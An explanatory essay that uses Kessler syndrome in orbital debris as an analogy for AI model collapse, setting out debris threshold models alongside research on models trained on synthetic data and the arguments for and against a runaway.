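# Kessler syndrome as an analogy for irreversible AI cascades

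## The orbital debris model and its threshold

Kessler syndrome is growth in orbital debris that continues without new launches, because objects already in orbit collide and create more debris. It is named after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler. In 1978, he and his colleague Burton Cour-Palais published a calculation of how often satellites would collide and how much new debris the collisions would create. Some writers have since used the idea as an analogy to ask whether AI could set off a harm that sustains itself and that nobody can undo, as debris may do in orbit.

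The usual candidate for an AI counterpart to orbital debris is polluted training data. A model learns from a training corpus of text, images or other data. Synthetic data, which come from a model rather than from people or measurement, can circulate on the web and enter the corpora of later models. Researchers have studied whether this leads to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. Definitions of the term vary. Few texts explicitly compare this process with orbital debris, so most of the evidence for judging the comparison comes from separate literatures on debris and model collapse. The debris literature supplies the vocabulary: a stock, a source that adds to it, a sink that removes from it, and self-sustaining growth, which continues after outside additions stop because the stock produces more of itself.

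### The collision rate of 1978

Kessler and Cour-Palais adapted a method from the study of the asteroid belt. As Lafleur (2011), in *Extension of a Simple Mathematical Model for Orbital Debris Proliferation and Mitigation*, summarises it, they wrote a single equation for the global collision rate in terms of three quantities: the spatial density of objects, their average relative velocity and their cross-sectional area. The reasoning is the same as for molecules in a gas. A satellite with collision cross-section σ, moving at speed v relative to its neighbours, sweeps out a volume σv every second. If each cubic kilometre holds S objects, the satellite meets Sσv of them per second on average. A region of volume U holds SU satellites in the same position, and since every collision involves two objects the total must be halved:

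collisions per second = ½ S² σ v U

The collision rate rises with the square of the density of objects, because each collision involves two of them. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) contrasts this with explosions of leftover fuel, which were a major source of debris for decades. Doubling the number of abandoned rocket stages doubles the debris from explosions but quadruples the debris from collisions. If the number of objects keeps growing, collisions must eventually produce more debris than any source that grows only in proportion to that number.

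The inputs were crude. *The Kessler Syndrome*, a 2010 retrospective by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, reports that a random sample of 125 objects stood in for a catalogue of 3,866, with an average collision cross-section of 4 square metres. As a rough check, if 3,866 such objects were spread evenly through low Earth orbit, between 200 and 2,000 km up, with a relative speed of 7.5 km per second, the formula would give about 0.006 collisions a year, compared with the 1978 figure of 0.013. The 1978 figure should be higher, because real satellites crowd into a few bands of altitude and the collision rate depends on the square of density.

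On the 1978 assumptions, each collision would add several hundred objects large enough for radar to catalogue, and far more small fragments. Kessler and Cour-Palais forecast that collisions would become an important source of debris around 2000, that the small fragments would soon endanger spacecraft more than natural meteoroids do, and that the debris would then grow exponentially "even though a zero net input may be maintained". The forecast has held up fairly well. The catalogue grew by about 300 objects a year, slightly below the lowest of the three growth rates they had assumed. That lowest rate implied two collisions by 2009, both catastrophic. By then there had been four accidental collisions between catalogued objects, one of them catastrophic. Kessler points out that four events are too few to show much about the rate.

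### Critical density, unstable regions and runaway regions

The idea of a critical threshold came after the 1978 paper. Kessler wrote in 2009 that the paper had not predicted that the environment of its day was above such a threshold, a possibility that was not studied in detail until more than ten years after the paper. Kessler derived the critical density in *Collisional Cascading* (1991). It is the concentration of objects in an orbital band above which collisions make fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them. Drag from the thin air at these altitudes slowly lowers every orbit until the object burns up. To find the balance point, Kessler assumed that operators replace large objects as they fall out of orbit, so he only had to compare how fast fragments are created and removed.

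*Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Kessler and Anz-Meador, 2001) split the critical density threshold in two to try to correct a common belief that debris begins to grow exponentially as soon as critical density is reached. The split depends on how many dangerous fragments a breakup produces. At 10 km per second, a fragment with more than about 1/1,250 of a satellite's mass destroys it completely, so 0.68 kg is enough to break up an 850 kg spacecraft. Kessler and Anz-Meador estimated that a single breakup makes about 90 fragments able to destroy another satellite of the same mass. They used data from a 1985 US Air Force test, in which a projectile hit an 850 kg satellite, and from a laboratory test on a smaller one.

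Those fragments take years to sink through the band, and each may hit an intact satellite on the way. G is the average number of further breakups that one breakup causes in this way. It rises with the number and size of the intact objects and with the number of dangerous fragments per breakup, and it falls where the air is denser. If G is 0.5, one breakup causes on average 0.5 more, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of two including the first, and the fragment population settles at a finite level. In Kessler and Anz-Meador's equation, that level is proportional to 1/(1 − G), so it goes to infinity as G approaches 1.

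A region is *unstable*, in their terms, if a finite equilibrium exists but lies above the current number of fragments, so debris will increase and then level off. A region is *runaway* if G has reached 1 and no equilibrium exists while operators maintain the intact population. With the cross-sections researchers now use for satellites below 1,020 km, the unstable threshold is roughly an eighth of the runaway threshold, so "past the threshold" can describe very different situations.

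In this model, the number of intact objects alone determines the eventual size of the fragment population, so an explosion or an anti-satellite test does not trigger instability. Kessler and colleagues state that such events only shorten the time an unstable environment takes to reach equilibrium.

### A toy model

A single equation is enough to show how a threshold arises from a source and a sink. It is a toy, with round numbers chosen for convenience:

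dD/dt = L − D/T + kD²

D is the number of objects in orbit, and L is the number launched each year. T is how long an object stays in orbit before drag brings it down, here 100 years, so one object in a hundred falls each year. The last term is the number of objects that collisions add each year. Its coefficient k, set at 0.000001 a year, combines the chance of a collision with the number of pieces it makes. Kessler's 2009 figures, one catastrophic collision every eight years among 13,000 objects with several hundred pieces from each, imply a k about a third as large, so the toy model somewhat exaggerates the danger.

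If launches stop, drag removes debris as fast as collisions produce it when D/T = kD², or D = 1/(kT) = 10,000. With 9,000 objects, drag removes 90 a year and collisions add 81, so the orbit slowly clears. With 12,000, drag removes 120 a year and collisions add 144, so the debris grows even without launches.

Steady launching brings the tipping point down and creates a second, stable level below it.

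| Launches a year | Stable level | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 24 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 26 | none | none |

The two levels meet at L = 1/(4kT²) = 25 launches a year. Above that rate, no stable level exists.

Two features of the toy model matter for any analogy. First, crossing a threshold need not look dramatic. At 26 launches a year, starting from an empty orbit, the population takes nearly 3,000 years to run away, and for much of that time it stays near 5,000 objects, with a net gain of little more than one a year. Second, returning to an earlier launch rate may not reverse the growth. If operators launch 24 a year, raise the rate until 7,000 objects are in orbit, and then return to 24, the debris keeps growing because 7,000 is above the tipping point for that rate. Stopping launches altogether would still reverse the growth,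 since 7,000 is below 10,000, the tipping point with no launches. The growth is strictly irreversible only above 10,000, where removing its original cause no longer undoes it.

The toy model simplifies orbit in several ways. Its collision term can grow to infinity, whereas the mass in orbit is finite and collisions eventually use up the large objects that sustain them. It also has one altitude and a constant T, although fragments fall sooner when solar activity swells the upper atmosphere. Lafleur, who models orbit with the same launch, drag and collision terms but counts satellites and fragments separately, puts the average life of a fragment at 47 years when the Sun is most active and 323 years when it is least active. Separate counts also change the threshold. A sudden burst of debris can push D past the threshold in the toy model, but not in Kessler and Anz-Meador's model, where the threshold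 is a number of intact satellites.

The toy model also leaves out avoidance manoeuvres, which real satellites make increasingly often. MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded* reports that the share of satellites making more than ten a month rose from 0.2% in 2019 to 1.4%, or about 340 spacecraft, in early 2025.

### The state of low Earth orbit

On 10 February 2009, the working communications satellite Iridium 33 and the defunct Russian satellite Kosmos 2251 collided about 790 km above Siberia at more than 11 km per second. It was the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, and Kessler called it the first clear example of what the 1978 paper had predicted. Trackers eventually catalogued more than 2,000 fragments. A month after the collision, Kessler expected hundreds of them to be able to destroy another satellite. Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number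 of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, a 2025 update of the 2001 paper, later estimated the fragments' masses and put the number at 137, of which only 25 came from Iridium 33. They suspect that part of that satellite escaped the impact. Their median across six breakups, in orbit and in the laboratory, is 112 dangerous fragments per satellite, close to the 2001 paper's figure of 90.

In NASA's LEGEND simulation, which averages many randomised futures, debris grows even if launches stop. Kessler and colleagues report a run with no launches after 2004, in which the number of objects between 900 and 1,000 km rose throughout the following 200 years. That band held about 500 intact objects, above the runaway threshold of around 400. With no replacements, drag and collisions would eventually bring the intact population back below 400, so the growth is temporary, though it would last for centuries.

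The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) estimates that over 1.2 million objects larger than 1 cm are in orbit, including over 50,000 larger than 10 cm. Fewer are tracked. A chart of US Space Force data in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* shows the number of tracked objects in low Earth orbit passing 25,000 in 2024, with debris the largest category. According to heise online's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit*, ESA says there is scientific consensus that the amount of debris would keep growing even without further launches. But this claim covers fragmentation of every kind, and most new debris in 2024 came from breakups that involved no collision, so the claim supports the forecast of growth better than the view that collisions already drive it.

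In the most direct recent test of the thresholds, Lewis and Kessler compared the satellites and rocket stages in orbit in March 2025 with updated versions of both critical numbers. Every altitude between 420 and 1,000 km was above the unstable threshold. The population was at or above the runaway threshold from 520 to 620 km, and well above it from 620 to 1,000 km. In the 1999 data, only altitudes from 800 to 970 km had reached the runaway threshold, and none did if rocket stages, for which collision data are lacking, were excluded. In the 2025 data, the runaway result holds even without rocket stages. The thresholds had hardly changed in the meantime, but the number of active spacecraft had grown from about 1,000 to nearly 12,000, chiefly because companies had begun to deploy large constellations such as Starlink.

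That origin is also the result's weak point, because the model treats every intact object as if it drifted at random, and many of the new satellites can steer. Lewis and Kessler considered accounting for collision avoidance but decided against it because radar misses some lethal fragments, new debris takes time to enter the catalogue, and many small accepted risks add up across a large constellation. These are fair reasons not to assume perfect avoidance, but weaker reasons to assume none. The runaway finding is therefore less secure around 550 km, where steerable satellites are concentrated, than higher up among the old rocket stages and dead spacecraft.

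### How fast, and how final

Kessler never meant "Kessler syndrome" to describe a process of days or months, though in popular accounts the cascade seals off the planet within hours or days. Kessler and colleagues cite an episode of the Japanese animated series *Planetes* in which collisions produce billions of fragments in a very short time and cut the Earth off from space. In 1991 Kessler estimated that there would be one breakup every 10 to 20 years if nothing more were added to the unstable regions. The 2010 retrospective estimates that a significant change in small debris would take decades at the densities of that time, and that anything like losing access to space would take much longer.

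Kessler warned in 2009 that large constellations or anti-satellite warfare could create conditions in which one failure leads to many within much less than a year. According to the CRASH Clock, a recent measure described by TechSpot, the first major collision would come in 5.5 days if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre. The figure shows how heavily present safety depends on manoeuvring, but it does not measure how long a cascade would take.

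The damage also lasts much longer at higher altitudes. All the catalogued fragments from the 1985 test, at 525 km, re-entered within about 15 years. Many of those from China's 2007 anti-satellite test, at 860 km, will stay in orbit for decades or centuries. Kessler and Anz-Meador calculate that massive fragments from above 1,350 km take about 8,000 years to sink to 1,000 km.

Whether debris could close off space depends on how long spacecraft are exposed to it. Lafleur estimated that a satellite in a low Earth orbit that had reached equilibrium would face an average 2.8% risk of catastrophic collision each year. That would be a serious burden for anyone who wants to keep a satellite there for a decade. At the same rate, a spacecraft that spends one hour crossing the region on its way outward would face a risk of about three in a million. Even a thousandfold increase in debris would raise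 that risk to only about 0.3%. Some authors list a complete loss of access to space as a worst case, but losing the use of particular orbital bands is more likely.

People could also reverse the process by removing objects from orbit. In LEGEND runs from around 2010, debris stopped growing if operators removed 90% of new satellites and rocket stages within 25 years of the end of their missions, and if someone also retrieved five well-chosen large objects a year. Those runs predate the constellations, so the required number of retrievals would presumably be higher now. Orbital debris is thus irreversible only in the sense that ending launches does not end the growth.

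### When launches respond to the risk

All these models take launches as given, but in practice operators decide whether a launch is worth the money. Rao and Rondina (2023) model that decision in *The Economics of Orbit Use*. They define Kessler syndrome as a set of states from which the debris stock diverges to infinity. These states form a "Kessler region" on a chart of satellites against debris, and the region's boundary depends on how operators will behave once the orbit is inside it.

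In the simplest version of the model, a satellite costs F to launch and earns π in each of two periods if it survives. Its chance of survival falls as the number of objects in orbit rises, and collisions in the first period leave fragments that lower the odds of survival in the second. International law lets anyone use any orbit, so operators keep launching until the expected profit from one more satellite is zero. They ignore the danger that each new satellite poses to everyone else's. A single owner of the whole orbit would take that danger into account and launch fewer satellites.

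Rao and Rondina find that runaway debris growth can occur under open access when pieces of debris can collide with each other. It can occur even under a single owner if early returns outweigh later losses. In an earlier model by Adilov, Alexander and Cunningham (2018), orbits became unprofitable before they became physically unusable, which suggested that profit-seeking would prevent a runaway. Rao and Rondina trace that result to the model's assumption that such collisions never happen. In their main calibration, runaway growth begins between 2040 and 2184, and the date is very sensitive to the assumed rate at which debris produces more debris.

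The disagreement with Kessler's models is smaller than it looks. Kessler and Anz-Meador could get a runaway without collisions between fragments because they assumed that operators replace every satellite they lose. Profit-seeking operators would stop replacing them, and growth could then continue only if debris multiplied without new satellites. In the toy equation, this means L falls as D rises. If L falls steeply enough, the limit of 25 launches a year disappears, but the tipping point remains at 10,000 objects.

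## The case that AI output can build up like orbital debris

Explicit comparisons of AI to Kessler syndrome appear in essays, fiction and online comments rather than in research papers, and their writers are concerned about different harms.

*The Debris Loop*, an essay written from the standpoint of 2026, applies the comparison to software that companies build with AI coding tools. The essay argues that cost used to limit what firms built, because a firm that had to pay a team for six months asked hard questions before it began. Now that AI tools have cut the work to a few weeks, firms build much more, and every product needs updates, hosting and customer support. In the essay's imagined company, the team shrinks from ten to seven while the range of products grows. Support work uses up the engineers' time, and managers use AI to fix problems that AI caused. The "collisions" in this analogy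 are between neglected software and the firm's limited staff and money.

This loop depends on managers' decisions. Old software does not write new software, so the growth ends when managers stop commissioning more, whereas debris above the critical density keeps multiplying after launches stop. The essay concedes that software can be turned off, though leaders who have committed to a product are often unwilling to do so.

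An online short story goes further, describing two parallel disasters. Anti-satellite tests start a debris cascade, while a small trading program that runs on idle computers mutates, copies itself through the internet's infrastructure and makes parts of the network unusable. Like debris, the program multiplies without outside additions. But the events are invented, and the mechanism is closer to a computer worm than to anything in research on training data. Another short story, *Welcoming Kessler* (Caudill, 2025), describes a faulty automatic manoeuvre that sends a satellite towards a collision. It isn't an analogy, because automation threatens to cause the real Kessler syndrome.

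The explicit use of the Kessler analogy that comes closest to describing polluted data is a single comment on an internet forum. The commenter suggested that machine-written noise might already be starting something like Kessler syndrome in human communication, and added that nobody knows how much pollution a culture can withstand.

Ordinary pollution is a more common comparison. *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI* describes AI-written "workbooks" on Amazon for its author's own recent book, and likens such products to heaps of rubbish floating in an ocean. But rubbish doesn't produce more rubbish. Crawford's *Eating the Future* comes closer to Kessler's idea in saying of cheap AI content, "Slop is waste, but it's also fuel." If the output of today's models is used to train tomorrow's, the stock of AI output may produce more of itself, and the strongest version of the orbital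 debris analogy depends on that possibility.

### Errors that compound

Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues named model collapse in 2023, in *The Curse of Recursion*, and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2024. They considered a chain of models in which the first learns from human data and each later one learns from the output of the one before.

Errors enter the chain at every step, for several reasons. Each model's output is a finite sample, so it omits some of what the model could have produced, most likely the rare things. The model may also be too simple to represent the true distribution, however much data it receives. Finally, training may produce a worse fit than the model could achieve. Each error may be small, but the next model's training data does not distinguish inherited mistakes from facts, so that model reproduces the mistakes and adds new ones.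 In an interview carried by Big Think, Shumailov compared the process to scanning a picture, printing the scan and scanning the print again, until the result no longer looks like the original.

IBM's *What is model collapse?* summarises the team's experiments, in which models trained on AI-generated data first lost information from the tails of the true distribution, where the unusual cases lie. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that this happens because generated data tend not to contain the rare content of the original. Losing the unusual cases first matters for the debris comparison because it could hide the damage. A model can keep answering common questions well while its coverage of obscure ones shrinks, and a test made up mostly of common questions would show little change.

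IBM's summary also repeats the phrase "irreversible defects". The description is fair within the chain, since later models have no source from which to recover what earlier ones lost. But anyone who still has the original data can repair the damage by training a new model on it.

Yarin Gal, one of the co-authors, told *Communications of the ACM* for its article *The Collapse of GPT* that collapse needs several steps, each depending on the output of the one before. Adding synthetic images once, for example to supplement scarce data for a model that identifies cancer, does not cause it.

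### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Researchers draw n numbers from a bell curve with variance σ² and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. They then draw n numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. They call this setup replacement because each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

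The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds:

expected variance = σ² (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the curve's expected variance falls by 1% each round, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. The average is higher because a minority of runs keep much more.

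The usual statistical correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, removes the bias, so the average variance over many runs stays at σ². But the variance in a typical run still drops to about 36% of σ² after 100 rounds, because changes in variance multiply. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance.

Each fit also moves the curve's mean by a random amount, so the curve ends up narrow and centred away from the true mean. Under maximum likelihood, the expected squared distance from the true mean equals the expected variance lost so far. After 100 rounds that is 63% of σ², so the mean is then about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began.

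Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast such losses occur. For bell curves, they found that the standard deviation falls to zero in roughly n rounds. This figure only gives the scale. In the example above, a typical run keeps over a third of its standard deviation at round 100 and less than 1% at round 500. A model that only records how often each word occurs loses a word after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the word's count in the original corpus.

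Rare words disappear first. If each generation writes as many words as the original corpus contained, a word that occurred once has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next generation. For a word that occurred ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Once a word is missing, the fitted model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

This is the clearest case of irreversible loss in the research, and it follows from arithmetic alone. Its implications for real models depend on n. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance, and web-scale corpora are far larger. Sampling error is therefore a weak threat to anything common, but a stronger one to a fact that appears in three or four documents, because the relevant sample is tiny however large the corpus is. The example also assumes that nobody adds fresh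 data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) finds that recursive training can survive if real data enter every round.

### A fixed share of synthetic data

Real training corpora mix human and synthetic text, and *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of such mixtures. In the paper, a model collapses when larger training sets stop improving it. Unlike the definition that fits the bell curve, this one does not require models to get worse from one generation to the next.

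Their main theorem concerns linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of d input features. True examples follow one set of weights and synthetic examples follow a slightly different set. The model trains on n examples, of which a share p is synthetic, and faces a test on true examples only. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately:

test error ≈ σ² d/n + p² c²

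Here σ² is the random noise in the examples, and c² measures how far the synthetic rule departs from the true one. The formula omits some smaller terms, which also vanish as n grows. Ten times as much data cuts the first term to a tenth, but the second term does not depend on n. With plenty of data, the regression settles on a weighted average of the two rules, which differs from the true rule by p times the gap between them. Squaring that difference gives p²c². Adding more data in the same proportions only makes the estimate of this wrong average more precise.

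If σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 features, the first term is 0.01 at 10,000 examples. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the second term is also 0.01, and the error can never fall below that floor. If 1% are synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, which the first term reaches only at a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues state that as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse. That is correct under their definition, but the floor at 1% is so low that a developer would reach it only after a long run of improvement.

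The theorem resembles Kessler's collision rate only superficially. The harm depends on the square of the share of synthetic data, as the collision rate depends on the square of the density of objects. But the collision rate determines how fast objects in orbit produce more objects, while the theorem describes the harm done by a fixed amount of synthetic data. The theorem contains no feedback, because the synthetic data come from one source and the model trains once.

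The theorem also gives a reason to think that clean-up would be hard. An obvious remedy is to give synthetic examples less weight in training. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate the best weight and find that, when the synthetic data are poor, it approaches zero as the number of examples grows relative to the number of features. In that case the developer should discard nearly all the synthetic examples, which requires identifying them.

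Their definition of synthetic data is unusually broad, however. It covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so careless human writing would count, and model output that matched the true distribution would do no harm. The result therefore applies to AI text only to the extent that the text is wrong or unrepresentative.

Dohmatob and colleagues also ran experiments beyond linear regression. They trained small neural networks on a standard set of handwritten digit images, mixing original labels with labels from another network. As the synthetic share rose, the gains from more data slowed and then stopped, and the effect subsided only as the share approached zero. For language, they trained GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, on simple children's stories, had it write new stories from the same prompts, and mixed the two sets in varying proportions.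 Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the improvement that came with more text. The researchers expected the improvement to stop completely, but did not observe this in the language experiment. The "original" stories had themselves come from a larger language model, Mixtral, which confirms that what matters is whether text comes from the target distribution or a distorted copy of it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

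Making a model larger does not always protect it from bad training data. In the language experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues trained models of 12, 18 and 24 layers on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with fewer than 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text and worse with more than 30 billion. Their theory predicts this kind of reversal. Poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, but once a model's size passes a threshold relative to the amount of data, further increases in size reduce the harm without eliminating it.

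### Feedback outside the training corpus

AI text can also affect models that nobody retrains, because many systems now look up documents to answer a user's question. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) examines what happens when mass-produced pages, written to rank highly in search engines, fill the pool of documents. Older spam repeated keywords and was fairly easy to filter, but AI-written pages are coherent enough to blend into search rankings and be used as authoritative evidence. The paper argues that watermarks and records of origin, which apply to individual documents, do not fully address a change in the whole pool. This route could work faster than model collapse because a page can influence answers as soon as a search engine lists it. It also looks easier to reverse, since removing the page from the index removes its influence.

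People can also be part of the loop. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models a population whose members pass distorted information to one another and also take some from AI, while verification and forgetting remove distortion. In each period, developers train new AI models on a mix of earlier data and current social content, so distortion that spreads among people returns in the next model. The paper uses the term "AI contagion syndrome" for when transmission between people amplifies distortions instead of damping them, even if the AI's own distortion stays fixed. This condition is much like critical density, since it marks the point where distortion is added faster than it is removed. But it is a condition in a model, and researchers would have to measure a real network to learn whether it applies there.

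A related loop would make AI output less varied without making any of it false. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models users who choose how much to tell an AI about what they want, and an AI that combines this with a general picture of people's preferences. The resulting outputs vary less than the users' preferences do. If developers then use those outputs as the next general picture, variety can fall further with each round, which the paper calls a potential "death spiral" of homogenization. This part of the model assumes that every user works with the AI, so no purely human output enters the loop, as in the bell-curve example.

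Human editing can act as a sink by removing errors from AI output. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) contrasts two versions of the web. In one, people correct language models' false statements before the text returns to training, and quality does not decline. In the other, crawlers collect everything without checks, and both the web and the models get worse. The comparison with debris is strongest in the second version, where output grows faster than anyone can check it.

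### Private gains and a shared corpus

Those who fear a build-up of AI text also have an economic argument. Its publishers, like Rao and Rondina's satellite operators, get all of the gain and bear little of the harm. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) describes news sites written almost entirely by AI and funded by advertising, fake travel guides on Amazon and AI-made videos aimed at children. Each item costs almost nothing to make and can earn its publisher money. The harm falls on readers, who must search through more rubbish, and on every developer who later collects text from the web.

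The same reasoning applies to people with no wish to deceive. *Gen AI snake eating its own tail* (2026) describes its author's regular use of AI tools to write code and learn new skills, and credits them with dramatic gains in productivity. It also argues that the tools are quietly destroying the ecosystems of books, forums and open-source code that made them possible. No single user could protect those ecosystems by giving up the tools, just as no single operator could keep an orbit clear by cancelling a launch.

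A developer that avoids training on its own models' output is still exposed to the practices of less careful developers. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* points out that models also interact unintentionally through data, when one developer's model learns from text that another developer's model produced.

Delay makes the problem worse. In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, the AI at first trains on mostly clean data, and its quality changes slowly. A growing share of the corpus carries distortion back into training only after the distortion has spread widely. Loss that starts with rare cases would be hard to see for the same reason. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* warns that as reputable writers adopt the same tools, their prose may come to resemble low-quality material, making the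 two harder for readers to tell apart. By the time the damage was obvious, the corpus could be too hard to sort for people to repair it easily.

Some therefore want action before the evidence is complete. In the Berkman Klein Center's *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024), the writer Judith Donath and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that the web will stop serving the public well if generative AI keeps spreading and nobody steps in. They think it is too late to stop AI from emerging, and call instead for deliberately designing and nurturing the places where people create and share knowledge.

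## The case that AI output does not set off a runaway

The best-known experiments on model collapse discard the original data after the first generation, which no developer has to do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this setup highly unrealistic. In practice, new AI text is added to a pool that still contains the old human text, so the next model can learn from both. The case against a runaway starts from what happens to models trained on that growing pool, a setup researchers call accumulation.

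### Ten generations with and without the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the answer for linear regression. The first model learns from T true examples, each with d features and random noise of variance σ². It then labels the same T inputs itself, with fresh noise of the same size, and so produces a synthetic batch for the next generation. Under replacement, each model inherits all the error of the model before it and adds an equal amount of its own. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that the error then grows in proportion to the number of generations:

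replacement: error after n generations = n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Under accumulation, each new batch joins all the earlier ones and the next model trains on the whole pool:

accumulation: error after n generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first generation's error. Its middle column covers a variant in which developers still discard the old data but make each synthetic batch as large as the accumulated pool would have been.

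| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The middle column grows slowly but without limit, so a larger training set is not enough to stop the growth. Keeping the old data limits how far each new batch can move the fit. When generation n trains, fitting the earlier batches together would give the previous model, and the new batch is centred on that model too, so only the new batch's noise can move the fit. Because the new batch is 1/n of the pool, it moves the fit 1/n as far as it would alone and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that the total error stays bounded, even though the true examples fall to a tenth of the pool by the tenth generation and eventually to almost nothing.

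Accumulating data keeps the error under the ceiling, but the model still gets slightly worse. With σ² = 1, 100 features and 1,101 examples per batch, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations it is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation. Ten batches of true examples would have reduced it to about 0.009, roughly an eleventh of the first model's error. The model trained on accumulated data has collapsed by the definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, which is that more data stop helping, but not by that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for error that grows without limit.

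The proof assumes that every batch has the same size and the same noise, that the features are independent and equally variable, that there are at least two more examples than features, and that the true relationship is linear, so the model can learn it. The setting is pessimistic because nobody filters the synthetic data or adds new real data. But it is also optimistic because every model trains on the entire pool, which requires more computation with each generation.

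Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under replacement, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth generation one model was producing words such as "possibilitant". Under accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also kept the error level over eight generations in a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules.

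The results for images of faces were less reassuring. Accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the images became less varied. Later models still produced faces of both men and women, but the faces no longer seemed to have glasses or other accessories. The researchers also mention an earlier experiment in which another team used a different type of image model and much less data. In that experiment, quality fell quickly even though the team kept the original data.

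### When the pool outgrows the training budget

If AI text grows faster than computing power, developers may be unable to train on all the available data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement and accumulation with a third approach, in which the pool of data keeps growing but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size from it.

Kazdan and colleagues first tested replacement and accumulation in three settings that earlier work had used to demonstrate collapse, including the repeated fitting of bell curves described earlier. Under accumulation, the curve's mean and variance both level off, and the paper proves the limits for a single variable. With 100 numbers per round, the curve keeps on average 98.4% of its original variance however many rounds follow, and its mean ends up about 0.13 original standard deviations from the truth.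 After 100 rounds of replacement, it keeps 37% of its variance and its mean is off by about 0.8 standard deviations.

The second setting was kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by drawing a small bump around each data point and adding the bumps together. On four standard sets of artificial data, the error rose quickly under replacement but stayed fairly stable under accumulation. In some cases, accumulated synthetic data improved the estimate by filling gaps between the true points. However, if the bumps keep a constant width, the error grows without limit even under accumulation, though very slowly. Statisticians normally narrow the bumps as the data increase, which prevents this.

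In the third setting, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The models again got worse under replacement and avoided collapse under accumulation.

The researchers tested the fixed budget in five settings, adding linear regression and language models trained on TinyStories. In all five, the error was higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They describe the decline as "slow and gradual rather than explosive", but no one has yet proved that it stops. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, simulated a simple version a million times over 100 generations. The error seemed to flatten out, but they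 could not tell whether it had reached a limit or was still rising slowly. The missing proof is the weakest point in the mathematical case, because a fixed budget may be closer to real practice than training on all the accumulated data.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on the subject. In one example, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called the increase collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

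Schaeffer and colleagues weigh the experiments by how closely they match real training, and predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They also calculate that in a simple model of word frequencies, total collapse would take so long, even under replacement, that people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. But total collapse means that only one word is left, and rare words disappear far sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material, and say nobody knows how much or how fast.

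### Selection and checking

Kazdan and colleagues call their experiments pessimistic because they do not account for data quality, whereas engineers filter training data heavily. People also filter AI text before it reaches a developer. Someone who asks a chatbot for five drafts may publish only one, after correcting it. Where publishers care about quality, the AI text on the web is therefore better than the raw output used in most collapse experiments, though the mass-produced pages described earlier show that many publishers do not care.

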